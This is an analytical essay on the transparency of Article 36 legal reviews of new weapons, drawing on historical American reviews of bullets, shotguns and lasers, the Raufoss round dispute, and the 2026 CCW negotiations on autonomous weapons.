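American policy has moved towards faster deployment. *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (The Conversation, 2026) describes a January 2026 AI strategy that mandated "any lawful use" of AI and ordered officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment. If lawfulness is the main limit, more depends on the lawyers who decide what is lawful. In November the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, reissued a memo meant to reform the slow approval of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected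 copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). He has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December that officials had set deadlines for working out the details. In 2017 the Defense Department's position was that urgent purchases still needed a legal review. Outsiders would now want to know whether urgent purchases still need one, and how much time the lawyers get.

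Britain's main addition is Joint Service Publication 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It covers every defence project that includes AI, from logistics to weapons, and requires defence organisations to work with a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The ministry presents the rules as partly an aspiration, "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It later published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report by the Responsible AI Senior Officers.

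In the public version of the directive, the ministry has replaced citations of other policies with the words "extant internal policy", though it maintains that this makes no material difference. Outsiders can read what project teams must achieve, but the second part, which contains the detailed practical guidance on how to do it, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for an AI ethics tool developed with the ministry's research laboratory.

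Australia's policy of March 2026 mentions Article 36 and requires staff to seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" on whether an AI weapon needs a review, and at what stages. The requirement to seek this advice is new, but the duty to conduct reviews still comes from the Protocol, although The Conversation credits the policy with mandating them. The policy also makes a named official accountable for each AI system and requires a written record when that responsibility passes to someone else, so investigators would know whom to question after an accident. But it contains no commitment to publish or even count reviews, and The Conversation finds it thin on testing, monitoring and reporting.

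The Australian Department of Defence once had a separate internal instruction called "Legal review of new weapons". A document it released under freedom-of-information law shows that it cancelled the instruction in July 2020 and issued a general one on legal services. The change may have been only administrative, but it left outsiders with one fewer document to request by name.

The Australian Human Rights Commission told the parliamentary subcommittee that Article 36 reviews "lack both transparency and accountability", since states need not disclose the outcome and nobody can make them carry out a review. The department replied, in effect, that it reviews all new and materially modified weapons. The subcommittee concluded that international law, Article 36 in particular, could regulate AI in weapons. However, the department's assurance that it obeys the rule does not answer the commission's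 complaint, which was about proof.

### What states tell one another

Governments have been more open in meetings with one another. Britain held the first international Weapons Review Forum in autumn 2015. There, fourteen states discussed their procedures among themselves and held open sessions with academics, procurement teams and industry.

Australia has since convened three expert meetings on autonomous weapons. The first, in Sydney on 28–30 March 2023, started from a study of everything states had submitted about legal reviews to the UN's expert group on such weapons over the previous decade. Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski describe the study in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). They found that states' positions had barely developed in that time, and drew six themes from the submissions, including transparency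 and the independence of reviewers. The meeting's participants turned the material into thirty "elements of possible good practice". According to The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot*, they also concluded that more transparency and information-sharing were key to spreading legal reviews and building trust between states.

The second meeting, held in Sydney on 16–18 April 2024, brought together government and non-government experts from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues (2024) report that officials spent the first day describing their national practices. The group then discussed topics including the role of industry, the security of the weapons, and transparency. Wolf and colleagues argue that legal reviews can build confidence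 when states share information about their "conduct and process", wording that does not call for sharing findings.

The Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security co-organised the third meeting, held in Geneva on 10–11 March 2025. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) describes the meeting's aim as improving state practice through the "voluntary sharing" of national procedures. Officials again presented their national procedures, and participants considered efforts by the ICRC, campaign groups and academics to support reviews.

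These meetings probably do more to improve reviews than to convince sceptics. A state without a procedure can copy one, and lawyers who face the same problems can compare solutions. But Wolf and colleagues describe a community of "like-minded" states, and neither Russia nor China was among the eight in Sydney, so the states most likely to doubt an American or British review were not there to question it. The community is also small. Sanders, who helped to write the 2024 report, had earlier written with Damian Copeland, the colonel who chaired the meeting. They warned in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that limited state practice and the lack of standard methods weakened reviews.

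A wider audience may eventually see some of this material. In *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* (2025), the Australian Government welcomed a new "Legal Reviews Portal" run by the UN's disarmament office and noted that it had contributed to the portal. The portal would let outsiders compare procedures without waiting for another questionnaire, though it will contain only what states choose to send.

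### Refusals, and the reasons given

In the 2016 account, the British government wrote that national security will always limit openness because reviews "inherently deal with classified material" about how weapons perform. This is a good reason to withhold trial results, but a weaker one to withhold a list of review dates. The government could compile such a list, since it records even its decisions that an item needs no review.

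The UK Ministry of Defence has also relied on legal privilege. Its staff guidance, *CN38* (2012), explains how to use section 42 of the Freedom of Information Act to withhold privileged legal advice. In *Ministry of Defence* (2022), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruled on the ministry's refusal to release the legal advice behind a government statement that Britain's nuclear deterrent, and a higher ceiling on its stockpile, complied with international law. The ministry cited national security, defence, the confidentiality of advice from the government's chief law officers, and legal privilege. The commissioner decided that privilege entitled the ministry to withhold all the requested advice. The summary of the decision records no ruling on national security or defence.

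That case did not concern an Article 36 review, because Britain does not apply the Protocol to nuclear weapons. But the ministry also describes its weapons reviews as legal advice, so it could use the same argument for them. If the argument succeeded, the ministry could keep a whole review secret without showing that releasing any page would help an enemy.

The ministry can be forthcoming when the question is narrow. In February 2020 a member of the public asked whether it had reviewed the Trident nuclear warhead under Article 36, and when. The UK Ministry of Defence (2020) replied about two weeks later that it had conducted no such reviews for its nuclear warheads, and explained why it thought the Protocol did not require them. The answer revealed little new, since Britain had stated that legal position when it ratified the Protocol in 1998. Even so, the ministry confirmed whether a review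 existed for one of its most sensitive weapons, which makes it harder to argue that the same fact about an ordinary weapon must stay secret.

The ministry gives a further reason for publishing less about AI. Its 2024 directive doesn't list systems that comply with its policies because, it says, compliance depends on how a system works rather than what it does. That reason rules out listing acceptable types of system in advance, but not listing the particular systems the ministry has already assessed.

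The Netherlands shows its weapons reviews only to officials who need them, because the reviews contain operational details and manufacturers' proprietary information. Belgium limits access in the same way but does not classify its files, so a restricted file does not necessarily contain military secrets. Germany decides each request for access under its domestic law. Sweden and New Zealand come closest to making reviews public by default. Members of the public can request Sweden's unclassified records, and New Zealand's reviews may be available under its Official Information Act.

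The United States seems to have become more secretive. Lawand and colleagues reported in 2006 that most American review reports were unclassified and could be requested. By 2017, the Department of Defense had told Boulanin and Verbruggen that the records were classified because they contained proprietary data and classified information. The two descriptions may cover different records. If they cover the same ones, the department has closed files it once considered safe to release and should explain why.

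### How much the published procedures prove

Published procedures give the most support to the claim that the reviewers were competent and free to reject a weapon. An outsider can check whether the reviewers are qualified lawyers, whom they answer to and whether they can block a purchase. But this evidence is only moderately strong. Suppose strict authorities publish a convincing account of their independence 90 per cent of the time, and rubber-stamp authorities do so 45 per cent of the time. An outsider who initially thought an authority equally likely to be either should, after reading such an account, put the chance that it is strict at two in three. With the approval rates used earlier, learning that this authority had approved a weapon would raise the outsider's confidence in that weapon from 50 to 71 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if the state had published nothing.

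What states have published partly supports the claim about the legal standard. States have disclosed which treaties and general rules they apply, and they differ over reliability and human rights law, for example. They have not shown how a reviewer applies those rules to a weapon's error rate.

Outsiders mostly have only general promises that weapons are reviewed before fielding. Nick Harvey, a former British armed forces minister, told parliament that every weapon to enter service since 1999 had been through a formal legal review. But he also had to apologise for citing a review of depleted-uranium ammunition that, as the campaign group Article 36 noted, had never happened. Because a minister can be wrong about whether a review exists, outsiders need a record of each weapon's review as well as a rule that all weapons must be reviewed.

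The published procedures give almost no support to the other two claims. They show who supplies the technical evidence, but nobody can judge from them whether 60 night trials were enough. They also show how some states turn conditions of use into orders. The Netherlands, for instance, puts such conditions into operating instructions or into directives from the chief of defence that bind all the forces. But outsiders cannot check whether soldiers obey conditions that stay secret.

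## Reviews that were published or challenged in public

Outsiders have occasionally read the findings of a review. Most published reviews are American, date from the 1980s and 1990s, and concern ammunition, shotguns or lasers. W. Hays Parks, a Marine colonel and lawyer, drafted most of them for the Army's Judge Advocate General, the head of its legal service. The Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks on the Means and Methods of Warfare* also lists his memoranda on experimental rifles and on expanding bullets for use against terrorists.

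### Sniper bullets and shotguns

The sniper memoranda dealt with the MatchKing, a target-shooting bullet with a small opening at its tip. The Hague Declaration of 1899 bans bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". The manufacturer called the MatchKing a "hollow point", a term lawyers also use for the banned kind. Parks (2012), in *Military Sniper Combat Use of Open Tip Match Ammunition*, explained that the opening results from a manufacturing method that improves accuracy, and that in flesh the bullet behaves like an ordinary military one. In the Army's trials it was 36 per cent more accurate at 300 metres than the existing match ammunition. Parks also used accuracy as a legal argument, writing in a memorandum (since reposted by shooters on a hunting forum) that the bullet helps a trained sniper to hit only the intended target.

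Word of these approvals did not spread well within the forces. Army lawyers approved the MatchKing bullet for competitions in 1980 and for snipers in all four services in 1985. In 1988 the Navy, apparently unaware of the 1985 opinion, bought 280,000 MatchKings with closed tips, hoping this would make them lawful in combat.

The shotgun review, which Parks completed in January 1997, reached a wider audience when The Army Lawyer, the Army's legal journal, printed a version that October. The published version gave the planned gun's maximum weight, its required range with buckshot (at least 40 metres) and its missions, from guarding prisoners to raids. It also gave British figures from the jungle war in Malaya, where a soldier's chance of hitting a man at close range was about one in eleven with an assault rifle and about twice that with a shotgun.

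Parks then took up two legal objections. The first was that a shotgun wounds a person several times at once, which might count as superfluous injury. Parks compared the shotgun with weapons that armies already accepted, such as the Claymore mine, which fires 760 steel balls, compared with nine pellets from a shotgun cartridge. The second objection was that lead pellets might flatten in the body. The military's pellets contain a little antimony to harden them, and tests showed only mild deformation at close range.

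Germany had raised both objections. In 1918 it protested that shotguns were unlawful and threatened to execute any American prisoner caught with one. Its 1992 military manual objected again, this time because the shot flattened. Parks wrote to the manual's author and concluded that the author had misread an old American pamphlet, which approved shotguns only if the shot kept its shape. Germany had relied on a published American legal opinion, and Parks could correct the misreading in public because his new review was public too.

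Even so, readers got only an article based on the review, which referred to the wound tests but did not include the raw results. They also learned that this was the first review of a combat shotgun since the department's review programme began in 1974, although American troops had carried shotguns as recently as the Gulf War. The lack of earlier reviews isn't necessarily a failing, because the older guns were not new weapons.

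### The laser reviews

In a 1988 memorandum, Parks concluded that soldiers could lawfully use a laser to blind an enemy. The ICRC published the memorandum five years later in a record of its own expert meetings, and most of the text is in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988). The memorandum covers lasers in general rather than a particular weapon. Parks pointed out that shell fragments, bullets and mines also blind people, and kill them more often. Parks also thought a ban would be odd because a rangefinder aimed at a tank could still lawfully blind the soldiers riding on it, while nobody could aim a laser at a soldier walking ten metres away.

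Parks also took several countries' failed proposals for a ban as an acknowledgement that such lasers were lawful, since nobody would need a new rule against something already illegal. This argument is weak because states often write treaties to confirm or clarify a rule they think already exists. Outsiders can see the weakness only because the Army let them read the reasoning.

Parks also wrote in the memorandum that he had considered intelligence briefings on potential opponents, an opinion from "a close ally" and another from a second American agency, and that none of them had directly affected the conclusion. Readers have to take that on trust, but they at least know what kinds of unpublished evidence he considered.

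The Army's next laser review did the programme more harm than good. In September 1994 Army lawyers reviewed the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted laser meant to disrupt enemy sights and binoculars. The Army released the review under the Freedom of Information Act, and Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) used it to show that the beam could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres). A month before that report, the Army had told a journalist the system could not blind troops "at tactically significant ranges". Both statements can be true only if 900 metres is not a tactically significant range, which is hard to accept for a weapon mounted on a rifle.

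The lawyers had also written that soldiers would use the laser only at ranges where the enemy was exposed to worse injury from other lawful weapons. They presumably meant this as a defence, but Human Rights Watch took it as an admission that the laser's purpose was to make enemies easier to kill, which undercut the claim that blinding is kinder than killing.

On 1 September 1995 the defense secretary, William Perry, prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision". The day before, the department had approved a contract for fifty prototypes of the system. In *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), Human Rights Watch welcomed the change but noted that the word "unenhanced" leaves out a soldier looking through binoculars. In October, states meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on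 blinding laser weapons* includes the released review in its account of the campaign, but it is hard to say how much the review mattered, since more than twenty European states already favoured a ban. The American legal view may not have changed. In a letter printed in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Dont hinder development of laser countermeasures*, a reader replying to an article of March 1997 insisted that the 1988 opinion was still the US position.

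### Why the Army could afford to publish

Little in these documents would have helped an enemy. Civilians can buy shotguns and MatchKing bullets, and knowing a shotgun's range would not much change how an army fights. Lasers are more sensitive, because goggles can block a beam if their maker knows its wavelength. But Parks could argue about blinding in general without giving any weapon's wavelength.

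The Army also had to answer critics. Germany had objected to shotguns, Sweden and Switzerland had objected to blinding lasers, and some of the Army's own troops doubted that they could use the MatchKing.

Parks's memoranda on sniper bullets, shotguns and lasers all ended in approval, while the review that embarrassed the Army came out through an information request. Outsiders should therefore treat the voluntary publications as a favourable sample, which is good evidence of how American lawyers reasoned but not of how often they objected. Outsiders also cannot count on further requests succeeding. According to Dienelt, Parks later took the view that reviews are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act because they are part of the government's internal decision-making.

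### The dispute over the Raufoss round

In 1998 the ICRC went beyond criticising a legal opinion and tested the 12.7 mm Raufoss multipurpose round itself. The round, a Norwegian design for heavy machine guns and large sniper rifles, contains a tungsten core, an incendiary mixture and a small explosive charge. It is designed to pierce the skin of a helicopter or light armoured vehicle and then burst inside. Read literally, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 covers the round, which weighs about 43 grams. The declaration, quoted by Finabel (2026), renounces any projectile below 400 grams that is "either explosive or charged with fulminating or inflammable substances".

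The most detailed account of what followed is a 2006 article in *Small Arms Review* by Parks, who led the American delegation and had reviewed the round. The article is angry and gives one side's version.

The ICRC had the round fired from 100 metres into blocks of glycerine soap, a substitute for flesh, and reported that some of the projectiles exploded. In December 1998 its representative took the results to American officials and argued that the round violated the Declaration. Parks had several objections:

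- Flesh springs back after a bullet passes, but soap keeps the shape of the widest stretch, so an ordinary bullet of the same calibre would have left a similar hole. The ICRC had not fired one for comparison.
- The blocks were 50 centimetres thick, whereas an average man is about 30.
- Troops are meant to fire the round at targets 500 to 1,500 metres away, by which time it has slowed down.

The missing comparison is a serious flaw if Parks described the tests correctly. The objection about range is weaker. Parks also wrote that neither American law nor doctrine forbids firing the round at people, and soldiers do meet enemies at 100 metres.

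Experts from Norway, Belgium, Switzerland and the United States met the ICRC in Geneva in March 1999. All four countries manufactured the round, so none was neutral. The experts agreed that a round designed to detonate on hitting a human body would be illegal, but denied that this one was designed to do so. According to Parks, the ICRC held that any chance of a single round exploding inside a person made the ammunition unlawful. The experts also rejected the test method and demanded a new test.

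The Swiss hosted the tests at Thun that September, with the ICRC observing. The testers fired into soap and ballistic gelatine from 100 metres, at reduced speed to imitate a shot from 500 metres. They also fired some rounds at full speed. Parks writes that no projectile exploded, but the official Swiss report suggested that the charge might have deflagrated, meaning burned very fast without detonating. This might have happened in six of eighteen shots after the projectile had passed through a great deal of soap, and early on in two shots fired at full speed. For the shots that imitated 500 metres, the report recorded that government experts saw no "major concern", because any deflagration came only after the projectile had passed through the equivalent of three men.

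Two years later the ICRC tried again, submitting *Ensuring respect for the 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration* (2001) to states reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Parks, the ICRC claimed in this paper that half the shots in the two series had exploded. Parks considered that plainly false. But if the two early cases were among the eighteen shots at Thun, the Swiss had possible deflagrations in eight of eighteen, or 44 per cent. The two sides may have disagreed partly about what to call the same marks in the soap.

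Norway answered on 21 December 2001, when Martin Sorby of the foreign ministry told the meeting that the ammunition "fully complies with the requirements of international law". No government disagreed. Members of the Norwegian parliament were less satisfied, and the defence ministry prepared its own analysis in response to their questions. In 2004 Bjarne Haugstad, research director of Norway's defence research institute, concluded that the Swiss had misread the smudges in the soap blocks. He thought gas from the small incendiary charge in the bullet's nose had flowed back into the blocks, and that the main explosive would have gone off only after the bullet had left them. He may well be right, but an incendiary charge would still have ignited during the bullet's passage, and the 1868 text mentions inflammable substances as well as explosive ones.

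The dispute ended without a new rule or an agreed finding. By 2006 more than two dozen countries had the round, and Australia and Belgium had reached the same legal conclusion as the United States. The ICRC still lists the 1868 Declaration among the treaties that regulate weapons.

More test firing would probably not have settled the dispute, because the parties disagreed about the law. If eighteen shots produced no explosions, the true explosion rate could still be as high as 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (0.85^18 ≈ 0.05). That result could never satisfy someone who thinks any chance of an explosion is too much, though a drawing of the fuse and a few test shots could satisfy someone who cares only about what the designers intended.

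Still, the ICRC achieved a good deal without any power to inspect. Four governments had to defend their conclusion with evidence, the Swiss put some awkward results on record, and Norway's parliament demanded an explanation. The second American review of the round, from 2000, was also published, with notes on both sets of tests. Parks dates the first American review to 1998, although a Navy board had cleared the round's explosive safety in 1985. If no lawyer examined the round in between, the legal review came very late.

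### Refusals, changes and conditions

A presentation for the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, quotes a motto of Parks: "If there is a legal issue, fix it." Parks did not consider a plain "no" effective legal advice. Where reviewers work this way, outsiders should expect to find more changes than refusals.

The best-documented reversal concerns a 6.8 mm rifle cartridge that an American special forces group proposed. In September 2003, after tests at an FBI laboratory, Army lawyers approved it. They also asked the laboratory to cut open some bullets from the production line, and these had a deep cavity that the test bullets lacked. The lawyers withdrew their approval. Since then, according to Parks's 2012 presentation, the laboratory has cut open every type of bullet under review.

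This case is stronger evidence of a working review than any of the published approvals. The lawyers checked whether the manufacturer was supplying what they had approved, found that it was not, and reversed their approval. Parks could describe this in a few lines without revealing anything useful to an enemy.

The MatchKing shows how a condition of use can continue to limit a weapon's use after lawyers have lifted it. The 1980 approval covered only competitions, because the Army's shooting team had asked about nothing else, and the boxes were marked "Not for Combat Use". Army lawyers approved combat use five years later, but the services still hesitated to request the ammunition. Parks says this kept it out of official use in the 1991 Gulf War. There was confusion again in Iraq in 2006, until someone corrected the wording on the box.

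### What carries over to AI

No legal review of an AI-enabled weapon appears to be public as of December 2026. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) note in passing, in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, that no state has disclosed an Article 36 review of an AI-driven cyber tool. Their claim covers only cyber tools, and they don't describe a search. The closest public documents are the American, British and Australian policies on military AI, which describe procedures but give no finding on a named weapon. An unpublished review could still be available on request. Sweden, for instance, releases unclassified decisions this way, and perhaps nobody has asked for the right one.

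A government could publish a general memorandum on AI, like the 1988 laser opinion. The memorandum could explain whether the government treats a failure to recognise surrender as a legal defect or only a technical one, and how it decides what error rate is tolerable near civilians. It would not need to mention Bramble, the invented gun vehicle. Outsiders could then judge the legal standard, but not whether the trials of any particular weapon were adequate.

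Outsiders would find it much harder to test Bramble than to test a bullet. The article *warfare is deadly bullets oughta be too* (2011) alleged that legal reviews of two newer American rifle rounds omitted some of the bullets' effects in flesh. Anyone with a rifle, the ammunition and a block of gelatine can check how those bullets behave. To repeat Bramble's surrender trials, a tester would need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the same cameras or recordings from them, and enough of the trial data to stage comparable scenes. The ICRC would have none of these. An enemy who captured a working Bramble might have most of them, but would have little reason to publish an honest result.

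A captured copy also goes out of date. The manufacturer of the Raufoss round switched to a less sensitive explosive in 1997, but both sets of tests used older ammunition, which gave the two sides another point to dispute. A captured copy of Bramble could be outdated within weeks, because its software could change that often.

Ballistics laboratories share some standards, such as mixing gelatine to a set strength and chilling it to a set temperature, yet the parties at Thun still disagreed about what they saw. Testers of AI-enabled weapons have no comparable standard for representing a person surrendering, who might be wounded, half hidden by smoke or waving a shirt. A surgeon can learn something about a bullet from the wound it makes, but if Bramble shot a farmer, the wound would not show whether the software, the operator or a bad map was to blame. The ministry would hold the logs that might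 show this.

The 6.8 mm case suggests checking that the version in the field matches the approved one. This should be easier for software, because a reviewer can compare the two versions bit for bit without cutting anything open. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they have neither copy.

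## Proposals for more openness, and how far states have accepted them

Proposals to open up weapons reviews differ mainly in what a government would reveal. Most concern process disclosure, in which a state shares or publishes who carries out its reviews, when, by what standard and with what powers. A few also call for findings disclosure, which covers what a particular review concluded and on what evidence, or for letting someone outside the ministry check the work. Governments have repeatedly endorsed voluntary process disclosure since 2003, but they have not jointly agreed to anything stronger.

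### Sharing procedures

In 2003 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings governments together with the Red Cross movement, urged states to set up review procedures. It also invited those that already had them to share their experience through the ICRC. The invitation required very little of governments, which is probably why they could all agree to it. States could decline without explanation, and those that took part had to talk only to the ICRC and other governments.

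The ICRC's 2006 guide gave the idea a stronger legal basis by interpreting the Protocol as allowing one party to ask another how it reviews weapons. But the reply may be only a copy of a regulation. The army that owns Bramble, the hypothetical gun vehicle, could send an excellent regulation without mentioning that Bramble's software had failed a surrender trial.

Boulanin and Verbruggen, who compiled SIPRI's 2017 survey of national procedures, expected openness to reinforce itself. States that describe their reviews can show that they take the law seriously, newcomers can copy a good procedure, and common standards may develop from shared practice. But a published procedure can help newcomers without showing that the state that published it follows it.

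Argentina tried to collect similar information in the UN weapons talks in Geneva, where it circulated a questionnaire on national review mechanisms in 2019. Standard questions expose gaps better than free-form statements do, because readers will notice if a state answers everything except whether its reviewers can refuse a weapon. But states did not have to answer, and Sanders and Cavdarski found that their positions had barely changed, which suggests that the questionnaire had little effect.

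Goussac and Liivoja also settle for some openness about process. But an outsider who knows only the procedure cannot tell which circumstances of use the reviewer approved for a particular system. In Bramble's case, the outsider might learn that a military lawyer did the review and could order extra tests, but not that the gun must stay locked at night.

### Opening the results, or checking them

The campaign group Article 36 and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic have pressed states to disclose the results of their reviews as well as the procedures, or to accept independent scrutiny.

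Publishing results would answer some questions at once. Even a one-page summary on Bramble would show outsiders that a review of version 2 existed and ended in an approval with limits. But the ministry would write the summary, and nobody outside could compare it with the file. A duty to publish could also tempt officials to keep systems out of review. For example, the ministry might not have to publish anything about software that only suggests targets if a lawyer decided that it was not part of a weapon system.

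With independent scrutiny, outsiders need not rely on a state's own summary of its review, but they must trust the scrutineer. Much depends on who appoints that person and which papers the ministry hands over. Plans to notify legislatures, or to let foreign experts comment on a state's reviews, have the same problem.

In a 2020 blog post, Marcos Kotlik asked whether anyone can check that states comply with the duty to review. No inspectorate exists to do this. The Protocol provides for a fact-finding commission, but it investigates grave breaches and other serious violations, and failing to conduct a review would probably not count as one.

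Some parts of compliance, such as whether reviews took place, would be fairly easy to check if states allowed it. Suppose a state fielded 40 new weapons in five years and skipped the review for four of them. A checker picks ten of the 40 at random and asks for the dated cover sheet of each review. The chance that all ten come from the 36 reviewed weapons is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30 per cent, so the checker has about a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. The cover sheets need not reveal any findings. However, the state supplies the list of 40 and could leave an unreviewed weapon off it. The cover sheets would also not show whether the trials behind a review were any good.

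### From a guiding principle to a shared draft

The most widely negotiated wording on openness comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. The United States, Russia and China are parties. Since 2017, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has discussed whether such weapons need new rules. The group works by consensus, so any one government can block proposed wording. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the options delegations first put forward ranged from a legally binding instrument to no further legal measures.

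In 2019 the parties endorsed a set of guiding principles. Principle (e) follows Article 36 closely, but applies only "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", so it adds no duty for a state outside the Protocol. It also does not mention sharing. On sharing, the experts' report of the same year suggested only that a voluntary exchange of best practices could be useful, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets.

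Six years later, the wording on exchanging practices had hardly changed. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was a working draft that the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between sessions. In the version of 18 December 2025, states "should" conduct legal reviews, and "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices between States is encouraged". When they exchange practices, states are to bear in mind "national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information".

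This narrow clause covers practices but not findings, and states can exchange information under it without giving parliaments or humanitarian organisations anything to read. Its two exceptions match only some of the reasons for keeping a file like Bramble's closed. They omit legal privilege and fear of embarrassment, but this does little for openness because a state may decline to share without giving a reason.

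The draft also applies only to systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator stepping in. It would cover Bramble but probably not Lavender and Gospel, the Israeli programs that suggest targets to human officers. Buchan thinks those programs need a legal review, and they are among the software that outsiders most want to know about. The ICRC (2026) told the group in August that it must not narrow its definition.

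Campaigners concentrated on the draft's use of the word "should". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a few participants in the talks objected that the draft treated legal reviews, testing and training as recommendations when they ought to be obligations. In March Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reminded delegates that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal duty, and wanted this part of the draft to become the basis for binding rules. A stronger verb would help establish that a state must review its weapons, but it would not help an outsider find out whether the state had done so, or how well.

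The main changes are easiest to see side by side:

| Text | Duty to review | When a modified weapon needs a review | Exchange between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principle (e), 2019 | "Must", within each state's obligations | Not covered | Not covered |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | "Should" | Significant impact on targeting functions or effects | Encouraged, with two exceptions |
| Draft debated on 2 September 2026 | "Must", within each state's obligations | Substantial impact | Encouraged, with two exceptions |
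| Redraft of 3 September 2026 | Reworded to allow for different national obligations | Material impact | No change announced |

### The argument in September 2026

The group held its last session under that mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 2 September it debated legal reviews, which were then covered in paragraph 39. The UN used speech-recognition software to transcribe these meetings, so individual words may be wrong, but the positions are clear.

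At several states' request, the chair had just replaced a shorter sentence on reviews with the wording of Article 36. In the United Nations (2026) transcript of the morning session, the American delegate rejected the word "must" and objected to reviews across a weapon's whole life cycle. The United States wanted to return to principle (e), which states had already negotiated carefully. Principle (e) has no clause on exchange, so replacing the chair's text with it would have removed that clause, though the delegate did not ask for the clause to be removed.

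The United States also wanted to delete or narrow the sub-paragraph on modified weapons. Its alternative called for a new review if a change could make every use of the system unlawful or substantially alter the circumstances in which forces may lawfully use it. This is legally tidy because it ties the new review to the conclusion of the old one. But for Bramble's battery-saving update, somebody would have to judge what the change could do before anyone had rerun the trials.

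Russia said it could accept the chair's sentence on reviews but wanted to drop the sub-paragraph on modifications, arguing that the concept of a legal review already covers them. Another paragraph required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, and Russia called this an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs. A government that takes this view of its own investigations is unlikely to let foreigners examine its weapons reviews.

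Türkiye, which like the United States has not joined the Protocol, objected to importing language from a treaty it had not accepted. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, Ukraine answered this kind of objection in the afternoon session. It argued that a paragraph on reviews would not impose Article 36 on anyone, since some states outside the Protocol review their weapons effectively while some parties have no procedure. Ukraine described weapons reviews as an emerging international standard and hoped the text would help that standard develop. That is a reasonable account of practice, but an emerging standard could alarm a state that wants to avoid new duties.

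Peru worried that the draft would weaken existing duties. It wanted to delete "as appropriate" from the text on states' reviews, in case anyone read the phrase as a retreat from Article 36. It also insisted that the draft keep reviews of later changes that affect how a system identifies, selects and attacks targets.

Britain was willing to bring the sentence on the duty to review closer to principle (e), as the United States wished. It saw the "particular value" of the provision in the next sentence, on voluntary exchange, which it said could build "international confidence in the standards applied to legal reviews". This claim is carefully limited to standards. Governments that compare procedures can gain confidence in one another's standards, but they learn much less about whether a reviewer applied them properly to a given weapon.

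Other delegations valued the exchange clause partly for its limits. Pakistan welcomed the safeguards for national security, considered the wording balanced and opposed changing it in either direction. The United Arab Emirates considered the exceptions essential to keeping the exchange voluntary and protecting sensitive technology. None of these governments asked states to share their findings.

Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them reconstruct how a system had functioned. This was one of the more useful suggestions for outsiders, even though the logs would stay secret, because without them even an investigator with full access could not tell whether Bramble had fired outside its approved conditions.

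The chair's redraft the next morning moved the paragraph on investigations in the opposite direction. In the United Nations (2026) transcript, he said he had reduced it to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Traceability remained elsewhere in the text. Britain had explained that term as the ability to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, data and decision logic, so the text may have kept part of Utrecht's idea under a different term.

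Britain also got its preferred threshold for modified weapons. The redraft replaced "substantial" with "material", a term more familiar to lawyers who review weapons. The state that makes a change would still decide whether it is material, and outsiders could not challenge that decision unless they heard about the change.

The chair removed another paragraph. Under the December version, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully, with a small exception for training and countermeasures. This would have given a failed review an explicit consequence. Türkiye had asked the chair to delete the paragraph, and the chair concluded that "shall" was unacceptable to some delegations while "should" might dilute existing obligations. Germany, New Zealand and Cuba were among the states that regretted or criticised the removal,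 according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the discussion that followed. Most of the critics were still ready to support the text as a whole.

By the last day, the provision on reviews had become paragraph 37 and still contained the word "must". Türkiye put its interpretation on record in a statement that the United Nations transcribed. It said that each state would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations, and that nothing in the report would require the sharing of "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". No delegation quoted here had asked for source code, but Türkiye evidently thought even a voluntary text might lead to such requests.

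The group adopted its report by consensus that night, 4 September. The clause on exchange probably survived much as it stood in December, since the chair announced no change to it and the states that mentioned it wanted to keep it. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), an article on the report's definition of autonomous weapons, has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?" That question also suits the paragraph on reviews, since Ukraine could regard it as a step towards a general duty, while Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that it created no duty.

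### What the Review Conference decided

The report went to the treaty's Review Conference in November with recommendations that the conference consider and endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The chair presented these recommendations to a preparatory meeting a week after the report's adoption, according to a UN transcript.

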